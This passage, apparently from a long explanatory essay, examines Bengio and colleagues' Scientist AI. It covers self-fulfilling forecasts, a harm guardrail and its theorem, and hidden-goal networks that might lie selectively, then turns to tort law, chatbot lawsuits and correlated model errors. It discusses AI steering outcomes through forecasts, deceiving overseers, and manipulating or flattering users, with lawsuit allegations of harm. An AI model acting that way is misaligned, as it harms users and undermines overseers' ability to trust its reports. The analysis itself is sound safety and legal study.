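Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Possible futures can be relabelled in ways that leave the past unchanged and swap only futures that are equally likely under the starting beliefs. The definition requires training to treat a Predictor and its counterpart under any such relabelling alike.

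Their example is a number that starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. The Predictor publishes the chance of a rise, and any forecast between 25 and 75 percent is self-fulfilling. A Predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting 75 percent when the number is below 10 and 25 percent when it is above, and every forecast would be accurate. Swapping up and down turns this Predictor into one that steers to −10, so consequence-invariant training can't favour one over the other. But the swap leaves a Predictor that steers towards zero unchanged, so the symmetry doesn't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge that it is hard to confirm from a system's behaviour that its training was consequence-invariant.

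### The guardrail

A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely some specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the program withholds it.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, and a 30 percent chance of harm if the user sees that estimate. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, releasing the estimate would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the user would get no prediction.

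The guardrail does withhold answers because of what they might cause. Bengio and colleagues accept this because people write its rules and can inspect them. But the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own risk estimates, so a Predictor that underestimated the risks of dangerous answers could cause the guardrail to let them through. Their main theorem concerns this possibility.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

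Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with never answering. They sort all possible Predictors into narrow *loss bands*, each containing Predictors that fit the training target about equally well. At any point in training,

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

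$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights. Training can multiply the dangerous share within a band by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any band is dangerous to begin with, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common there, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

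The proof is short. In each band $B$, the dangerous share after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, and averaging over the bands can't raise it:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B P(B)\,P(\text{dangerous} \mid B) \le C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B P(B) = C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The safety argument therefore depends on whether the two factors are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues argue that a large harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. The Predictor would have to misjudge perhaps 100 messages to each user. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

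But errors in a neural network are often related. If one Predictor in a million failed to recognise emotional pressure at all, that single flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, and about one Predictor in a million would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. They also concede that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors barely affected how well a Predictor fits its target.

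Bengio and colleagues expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if something it rewards happened to correlate with danger. Training on sales or approval is much worse, because the signal itself can reward harmful influence. But nobody has measured either factor. A network with random weights almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so ordinary sampling would hardly ever find the networks needed to estimate the starting share in the best bands. They suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

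The argument also assumes that the ideal posterior is safe with the guardrail in place. Thousands of answers could together add too much risk even if each adds an acceptable amount, so developers would have to check this assumption for each use. The theorem's measure of harm depends on what the data support, so if the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the ideal posterior will miss it, and a Predictor that misses it too may count as safe.

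The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, harm from honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact. The exclusion of agents matters a lot in practice, because Bengio and colleagues want to use the Predictor as a guardrail for them. An honest risk estimate would help with that, but it wouldn't prove that the whole system was safe.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

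An honest system still needs some way to choose between forecasts when each would be accurate if given. Rubi and Johannes imagine a question where a forecast of 80 percent makes the probability 80 percent, and a forecast of 30 percent makes it 30 percent. An oracle that minimises its expected squared error will choose 80 percent, because its expected error is then 0.16 instead of 0.21. An oracle that only reports its beliefs has no such preference, so something else must determine which number it gives. Rubi and Johannes think training might well produce the second kind, since calculating a probability is simpler than also working out which report would score best.

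Bengio and colleagues have the surrounding program, rather than the Predictor, choose what to announce. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and the program searches for announcements that would come true. If there are several, it chooses by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can choose the announcement that would come closest to being true.

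The reply shows where the choice should happen, but the program that makes the choice is now steering. If one stock forecast would raise prices and another would lower them, a rule that counts a crash as harmful will favour people who already own shares over people who want to buy them. If the two forecasts are equally harmless by the written rules, the program needs a further rule. It could choose the forecast closest to what would happen if it said nothing. That would limit its influence, but the program would have to estimate what would happen, much as a counterfactual oracle does. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues had suggested predicting what would happen in a world where the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. Such predictions avoid the choice, but publishing them would make the real world differ from the one they describe.

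### Goals from the network or from its data

Training might also produce a network that pursues a goal no one rewarded. It could predict accurately almost everywhere and lie only when lying would serve that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to underestimate harm in a consistent pattern across many questions, which would place it among the dangerous networks that are rare according to the theorem.

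This reply assumes the point in dispute. If an internal planner with goals is a good way to make accurate predictions, then planners may be common among accurate networks, and some of them may have reasons to mislead. As a second defence, the Predictor can reason through written statements and must give each one a probability consistent with the others, which makes a false explanation harder to sustain. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might hold beliefs it never puts into words, and that they have only partly solved this problem.

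*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 plan, objects that training on human writing would bring back an AI that can play a malicious character. The 2026 design addresses this with contextualization, in which the Predictor learns that a particular person made a threat and has no reason to make threats itself. This removes a reason to imitate people, but the Predictor would still be able to do so. It will know a great deal about how people threaten each other, because it must predict them, and Bengio and colleagues argue that someone could recover ordinary text prediction from an accurate Predictor by asking which continuation is most likely.

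The method is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. In politics or personal relationships, where the data contain few verified facts, the Predictor might learn to treat "this is true" as "people like this say so". Bengio and colleagues propose testing for this by asking the Predictor matched questions about a claim and about who would make it.

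### Retraining on a world the predictor has changed

A fixed dataset eventually goes out of date, so Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later observations, including the effects of earlier answers, and to train a new Predictor on the larger dataset. They argue that no Predictor gains from what its own answers will cause, because each training run still treats its data as fixed.

The concert example partly supports them, since refitting led to an accurate forecast and only selection for low error led to steering. But the two processes can be hard to separate over several generations. If a company uses one Predictor in Leeds and another in Bristol for a year, then keeps the one whose forecasts came true more often, it has selected for influence as well as accuracy, even if each training run followed the rules. The design forbids this, but no training method can stop customers from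 selecting this way.

Retraining can also preserve an accidental effect of an early forecast. If the forecast happened to push a market into one of two self-fulfilling states, later data would show only that state, and an honest Predictor would probably keep forecasting it.

### What the design gives up

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that can't act will learn less about causes than one that can, since data alone often fit several causal explanations. Developers who build the first kind would then fall behind laboratories whose systems explore. A commenter replied that causes usually come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly, so a system could learn a lot from records. Those records also include past experiments. In the 2026 design, people or a separate program can run new experiments and add the results to a later dataset.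 This meets the objection in principle but is probably slower than letting a system learn directly from its own actions.

Another objection in the post is that someone who asks how to cure cancer might get a plan that includes building an agent. The guardrail could withhold such a plan if it detected the danger. The theorem does not cover what happens when a user follows a released plan.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well a Predictor trained this way would perform. It is encouraging that the language models trained on resolved Polymarket questions got better at forecasting without any reward for influence. But those models had first been trained to imitate human text, while the full design would start from a network without that training. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data as an early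 test. That would take much less compute than training a Predictor from scratch, but the model might keep any goals it had picked up from human writing.

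## Foreseeability and responsibility in law

The safety theorem for Scientist AI does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, but courts have to decide who pays for the resulting harm. They often hold people liable for harm they should have foreseen, whether or not they wanted it. Most of the relevant law is tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wronged her.

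### But-for causation

The injured person usually has to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This is also the test for causal influence, and it excludes very little, since even a rain forecast can be a but-for cause of a business partnership.

Proving it can still be hard. In most civil cases, causation has to be more likely than not. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's million users would suffer some injury anyway, and its advice raises the number to 150. The advice has caused 50 injuries, but without further evidence each of the 150 people has only a one in three chance of being among them. If the advice multiplies the risk by $r$, that chance is

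$$\frac{r-1}{r},$$

which exceeds one half only if the risk more than doubles. Some American courts have used this threshold in cases about toxic chemicals. Chat logs may help a claimant get past it, because they record how one particular person responded.

Courts then ask whether the conduct was also a *proximate cause*, meaning a cause closely enough connected to the harm for the defendant to be held responsible for it.

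### Fireworks on a railway platform

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co.* (1928), the New York Court of Appeals split four to three over where to draw this line. A man carrying a small package wrapped in newspaper jumped onto a moving train. One guard reached out to help him in, another pushed him from behind, and the package fell onto the rails. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, and they struck Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train.

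Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway had not wronged her. The guards may have been careless with the package, but nothing about it suggested danger to someone standing so far away. In his view, carelessness wrongs only people whom a reasonable person would have seen to be at risk, so he did not decide the question of proximate cause. His test measures the foreseeable influence of the push, with an ordinarily careful person on the platform as the predictor. That person need not foresee the exact accident, so someone who releases a force known to be destructive may be liable even if it takes an unexpected path.

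William Andrews, who dissented, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, so if an act unreasonably endangers somebody, anyone it injures may sue. But he recognised that an act's effects can spread indefinitely, like ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, so he limited liability to harms the act proximately caused. He described this limit as "practical politics" rather than logic. He thought a court should consider how direct the connection was, how many other causes intervened, how distant the harm was in time and space, and whether a prudent person could have foreseen it. He admitted that the line could be arbitrary, as in New York's rule on fires. If a railway's sparks lit a man's haystack and the fire spread to his house and his neighbour's, he could recover his loss but the neighbour could not.

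The judges also gave their predictors different information. Cardozo's predictor sees a parcel wrapped in newspaper, while Andrews's knows there has been an explosion, which makes an injury 25 or 30 feet away quite probable. The more of the actual events a court assumes the predictor knows, the more harm the court will find foreseeable.

### Oil in Sydney Harbour

The leading case in England and much of the Commonwealth is *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. In October 1951 its crew carelessly spilled furnace oil, which spread to a wharf where men were welding. The works manager stopped the welding, made enquiries, concluded that the oil would not burn in the open and let the men resume. Two days after the spill, molten metal set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

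Until then, courts had followed *Polemis*, an English decision of 1921 about a board that fell into a ship's hold and struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The decision made a careless person liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule. In the Australian case, the trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, so they were not liable in negligence for the fire.

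The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, which was foreseeable. The Privy Council saw no reason why this minor damage should make the operators liable for the fire too. If it did, a neighbour with the same fire damage but clean slipways would get nothing, while the wharf's owners would get full compensation. The judges added that foreseeability can also extend liability, so a defendant who could have foreseen the intervening events should not escape it just because the harm was indirect.

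The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire later won their own case, known as *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*. The Privy Council decided in 1966, on the evidence they brought, that the Wagon Mound's engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire and had no good reason to let the oil escape. The wharf's owners could not argue this in their case because, if the engineer should have foreseen the fire, so should their own manager, and at that time his carelessness would have defeated their claim.

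A small risk can therefore be enough if the possible harm is large and the precaution is cheap. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs a chatbot company $2 million a year and spares each of its ten million users a one-in-a-million risk of an injury worth $1 million. It prevents ten injuries a year on average, worth $10 million, so leaving it out is careless by this formula, although nobody could have named any of the ten people.

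### The risk standard

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law published by the American Law Institute, replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability" and applies a *risk standard*. Under this standard, people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. In a standard example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot. He is liable if the gun goes off and hits someone, but not if it only breaks her toe, because the risk of a heavy object falling on her toe was not what made it careless to give her the gun.

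If an assistant carelessly tells a patient to double her dose and she is poisoned, the poisoning is within the risk that made the advice careless. If a tram hits her on the way to the pharmacy, that injury is outside the risk, even though she would have stayed home without the advice. The standard excludes most of an answer's unpredictable indirect effects without anyone having to trace them.

Intention widens the scope of liability under the Restatement, so someone who intentionally causes a harm can be liable for it even if it was unlikely. A man who tries to injure his rival by a method with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, and succeeds, can't use the odds as a defence.

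### When somebody else makes the choice

A written answer usually does harm only if a person acts on it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the causal chain. In their example, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If a breeze spreads the flames, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused the fire.

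Much human action falls short of this standard. People who act on false information, under threat or in severe mental distress have not freely chosen what follows. A patient who trusts a wrong dose chooses to take the pills but not to be poisoned, so her choice doesn't break the chain of causation. Two suits against OpenAI make claims of this kind. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that bad medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI would have a better defence if the woman or the man had known that the advice was dangerous and followed it anyway.

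A person who induces another to act also remains responsible, even if the other person acts freely. For Hart and Honoré, inducing someone means giving her a reason to do something and intending her to do it. Inducement of this kind is steering. An urgent message written to make a customer buy would count, but a plain rain forecast would not. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit that alleges inducement and deception. The suit claims that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a personalised plan for murdering him.

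Another person's act also doesn't break the chain of causation if the defendant had a duty to guard against that very act. In a 1948 English case, a decorator left a house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay for it, because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out. In California, the 1976 *Tarasoff* decision required psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens.

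Whether AI companies have a similar duty is now in dispute. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 allege that OpenAI failed to report the killer after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the families' allegation is accurate, it would be much harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known what the Tumbler Ridge killer planned.

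The risk standard gives free choices less weight than Hart and Honoré did. Someone else's crime is within the scope of liability if the danger of such a crime made the defendant's conduct careless. American courts traditionally treated suicide as breaking the causal chain but made exceptions, for instance when the defendant had custody of the person or had caused the mental condition that led to the death.

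When a person acts between an AI's answer and the harm, her act affects legal responsibility most if she understands what she is doing and nobody has a duty to stop her.

### Grades of fault

Criminal lawyers distinguish four states of mind, which the American Law Institute set out in its Model Penal Code of 1962. The table applies them to a company that uses an AI adviser to sell travel insurance. The harm is that the adviser's messages make some customers ill with worry.

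| Grade | State of mind | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the harm | Has the adviser frighten customers in order to make them ill |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the harm | Wants only sales, but knows the messages will make a particular customer ill |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignores a substantial, unjustified risk | Reads complaints about panic attacks and changes nothing |
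| Negligence | Should have noticed such a risk but didn't | Never checks how customers react |

Tort law generally counts either purpose or knowledge as intent. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money legally intends the passengers' deaths, though not under the formal definitions. But knowing that a large activity will hurt somebody is usually not enough. A company that builds skyscrapers can be almost certain that some worker will be injured over the years, and the Restatement does not treat those injuries as intentional.

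Negligence is often enough for ordinary compensation. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at his phone can be liable even though he didn't aim at her and may not have known she was there. Higher grades of fault, such as recklessness, matter more for crimes and for punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. Seven suits described by Fortune (2025) allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. If proved, this would support a finding of recklessness as well as negligence.

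In law, therefore, influence can matter even if nobody *aimed* it. The law comes closer to requiring that influence be *aimable*, since a harm that a reasonable person could foresee is often one that somebody could have caused on purpose. But a distracted driver who hits a cyclist he hadn't seen is liable because he should have been looking, even though he could not have aimed at the cyclist. Under strict liability, which applies to some dangerous activities and defective products, a defendant may have to pay damages even after taking all reasonable care.

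### Chatbots in court

Almost everything in the chatbot cases is still an allegation. None of the suits described here seems to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the makers of the companion service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The defendants argued that she was trying to restrict protected speech, that product liability doesn't apply to services or ideas, and that she had not identified any legal duty (*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case (Tech Policy Press, 2025). She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

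Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project emphasise that the court also found their allegations about Google sufficient, including that it actually knew of the harms. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The court therefore did not find that Google knew. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so nobody tested those facts at trial.

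In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Their complaint relies heavily on what the company could have known. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, it alleges that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. In November 2025 OpenAI denied causing the death, citing misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to help more than 100 times.

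The California Superior Court (2026) coordinated *Raine* with similar cases over the objection of Adam's father. The order covered twelve cases in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

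One main dispute in the families' lawsuits against OpenAI is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically seen software as a service. Publishers have also usually escaped liability for what a book says. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The families therefore challenge ChatGPT's design, such as choices that favour emotional intimacy over safety.

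Plaintiffs could lose the argument that an AI system is a product and still win in negligence. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that social media platforms were not products but let a negligence claim proceed. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The claims against OpenAI have not led to such a finding, and the verdict against Meta and YouTube concerns feeds of other people's posts rather than answers that a company's own system wrote.

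Harm to people who never used the chatbot raises Cardozo's question again. The estate of Suzanne Adams, aged 83, alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself, according to Fortune (2025). Under Cardozo's approach, the estate would have to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen a danger to people around a deluded user, as well as to the user. In a separate federal suit over the same deaths, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the case for the California proceedings. According to the Daily Journal, he explained that a failure to warn depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The ruling was procedural and did not decide who was responsible.

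Newer Tumbler Ridge suits also concern what OpenAI's staff knew. They allege that officials responsible for public relations overruled the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. A case about misleading statements may not require proof that a particular answer caused a particular injury, which would avoid much of the difficulty with but-for causation.

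### Manipulation and defective products in EU law

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation outright. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system there that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
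- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Because an effect is enough, regulators need not prove that a company set out to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm either. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines read the word "purposefully" broadly, although it seems to require intention. They say that a system can fall under the ban if it has learned manipulative techniques that its developer never intended, for example through training on human feedback. The therapy chatbot that learned to pick out gullible users would plausibly fall under the ban if its advice did significant harm. The insurance adviser probably would not, since a somewhat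 worried customer who buys a fairly priced policy has suffered little harm.

The preamble also exempts distortion caused by factors outside the system and beyond the company's control, which the company may not have been able to foresee and prevent. So foreseeability still limits responsibility for unintended effects.

The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI, as a product, which settles for the EU one of the questions in the California cases. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not fault. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release when judging whether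 it is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The directive still does not treat information as a product, which could matter a great deal for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain but told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The directive does not clearly resolve whether a wrong dose from a chatbot should be treated the same way. The chatbot's maker could argue that the dose is also just information, while an injured user could reply that the chatbot is software, and that software which regularly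 generates wrong doses is defective.

### Whose foresight counts?

Legal tests of foreseeability assume that the defendant can predict consequences about as well as a reasonable person. An AI system may be able to predict effects that its developer can't. If it can predict that a certain message will push one reader into a crisis, and no engineer could have, the system could aim for that harm even though it is unforeseeable by the usual human standard.

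A company normally answers for what its employees know, but an AI system is not an employee or a legal person, so courts have no settled rule for attributing its predictions to the company. They could extend an old principle, illustrated by an 1872 case that the Privy Council discusses. A man washed a van in the street on a very cold day, and the water froze further down because ice had blocked a drain. A horse slipped and broke its leg. The man was not liable because he didn't know the drain was blocked, but the judge said he might have been if he had had "reasonable means of knowing" this.

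A developer that can use its system to predict what a message will do may be able to foresee the harm it causes. Under Learned Hand's formula, the developer should make that prediction whenever the burden of doing so is less than the expected harm it would prevent. With a guardrail like the one in Scientist AI, the prediction would already be on record, so a company that released an answer despite a high risk estimate could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

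This approach could discourage companies from seeking predictions. If only recorded predictions counted against them, they could reduce their liability by recording none. Courts can counter this by judging a company by the predictions it should have obtained. The Privy Council warned that "after the event even a fool is wise," and courts would have to decide which questions a careful developer would have asked without relying on hindsight.

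A developer may also be unable to obtain some of a system's predictions, because the system might act on a pattern that it can't put into words, or give a false estimate. The revised directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. In a 1997 case about the earlier directive, the Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced available, but only if it was accessible. A forecast that the system would have given to anyone who asked seems accessible, but one that existed only as a pattern of numbers inside the network probably isn't, unless researchers had a working method for reading it.

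## Harm from influence that nobody aimed

An AI system can do harm that it neither wanted nor could have predicted. The claim that only aimable influence matters for safety depends on such harm canceling out. Butterfly effects do cancel out, because they are as likely to help as to hurt, but many unaimed effects repeatedly push in the same direction.

Suppose a million voters each read one answer from an AI system, and each answer changes its reader's chance of voting for Alice by half a percentage point. If every answer favours Alice, she gains 5,000 expected votes. If each answer favours Alice or Bob at random, independently of the others, the net shift is typically about five votes. In general, the typical shift is

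$$s\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $s$ is the size of each push and $\rho$ is the correlation between the directions of any two pushes. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the typical shift from 5 votes to 500.

A system can influence many people in the same direction without being able to aim at an outcome. A simple program that suggests the next word might complete "The new tax is" with "unfair" because most of the articles it learned from used that word there. It has no model of voters and couldn't swing an election on purpose, but it makes the same suggestion to everyone, so the effects add up.

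### Slanted writing assistants

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested what a slant like this does to people. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. With the favourable model's help, people were about twice as likely to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of them said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the model contradicted their own views, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

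*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study published in March 2026 by some of the same researchers, describes two experiments with 2,582 people in which warnings about the bias did not reduce its effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of its suggestions. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election, but a survey answer is easier to change than a vote. The researchers also slanted these models deliberately, so the experiments don't show whether ordinary products are slanted.

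Ordinary products have at least one slant that nobody seems to have intended. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own text 63 percent of the time. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

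The three models mostly distorted the writers in the same ways, and no two differed significantly in direction on any measure, so mixing the models would not have averaged the distortion away. Whether distortion cancels also depends on which effect we measure. If AI makes both left-wing and right-wing writers sound more extreme, the effects on an election may roughly offset each other, but the two sides will still seem further apart.

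In a later experiment, the AI versions also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had distorted the writer most and undetectable where it had done so least. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the distortion itself may persuade people. But the AI also changed weak writing more than strong writing, so some of the difference may come from comparing AI text with worse human text.

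### Many people, one mistake

When many people rely on one model, they may all make its mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with copies of language models that answered forecasting questions. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. The factor that increased the shift in votes now reduces the value of extra copies, so that ten of them are worth only

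$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.68} \approx 1.4$$

independent forecasters.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for shared developers.

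Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have gotten none. But some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, and good human recruiters would have rejected them too.

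Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a similar doubt about the multiple-choice results. Two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest questions in an exam, and models may agree for the same reason. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so the method treated shared mistakes as evidence of hard questions. This makes uniformity hardest to detect among the models that are most alike. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess agreement. The agreement reappeared as they added other companies' models.

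The harm depends on what people would have believed without the model. The model changed little if human advisers would all have made the same mistake, but it did more harm if they would have made many different mistakes, because those would have partly cancelled out and a single shared mistake doesn't.

There is little evidence so far that shared AI errors have spread to skilled forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure may exaggerate how alike the models are, since two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro then checked whether human forecasts on Metaculus had moved towards the models' answers after the release of ChatGPT. They had, but no more than expected from people learning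 the truth. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

Less expert users may rely on AI more, and a result about human teams suggests that they could then make the same errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that forecasters who could see their teammates' forecasts were wrong together 15 percent more often than forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such increase. The teams may not have been assigned at random, but the result fits the idea that people share errors when they share a source of information.

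Shared errors can do harm even if nobody knows which way they will go. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1 percent chance of failing in any given year. On average, one bank fails per year, whether the banks fail independently or all use the same AI risk model and fail together. Independent banks would produce more than five failures in a year only about once in 2,000 years, but banks that share a model would all fail about once a century. If 100 failures at once do more than 100 times the damage of one, sharing the model raises the expected damage.

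### Delusions that a chatbot confirms

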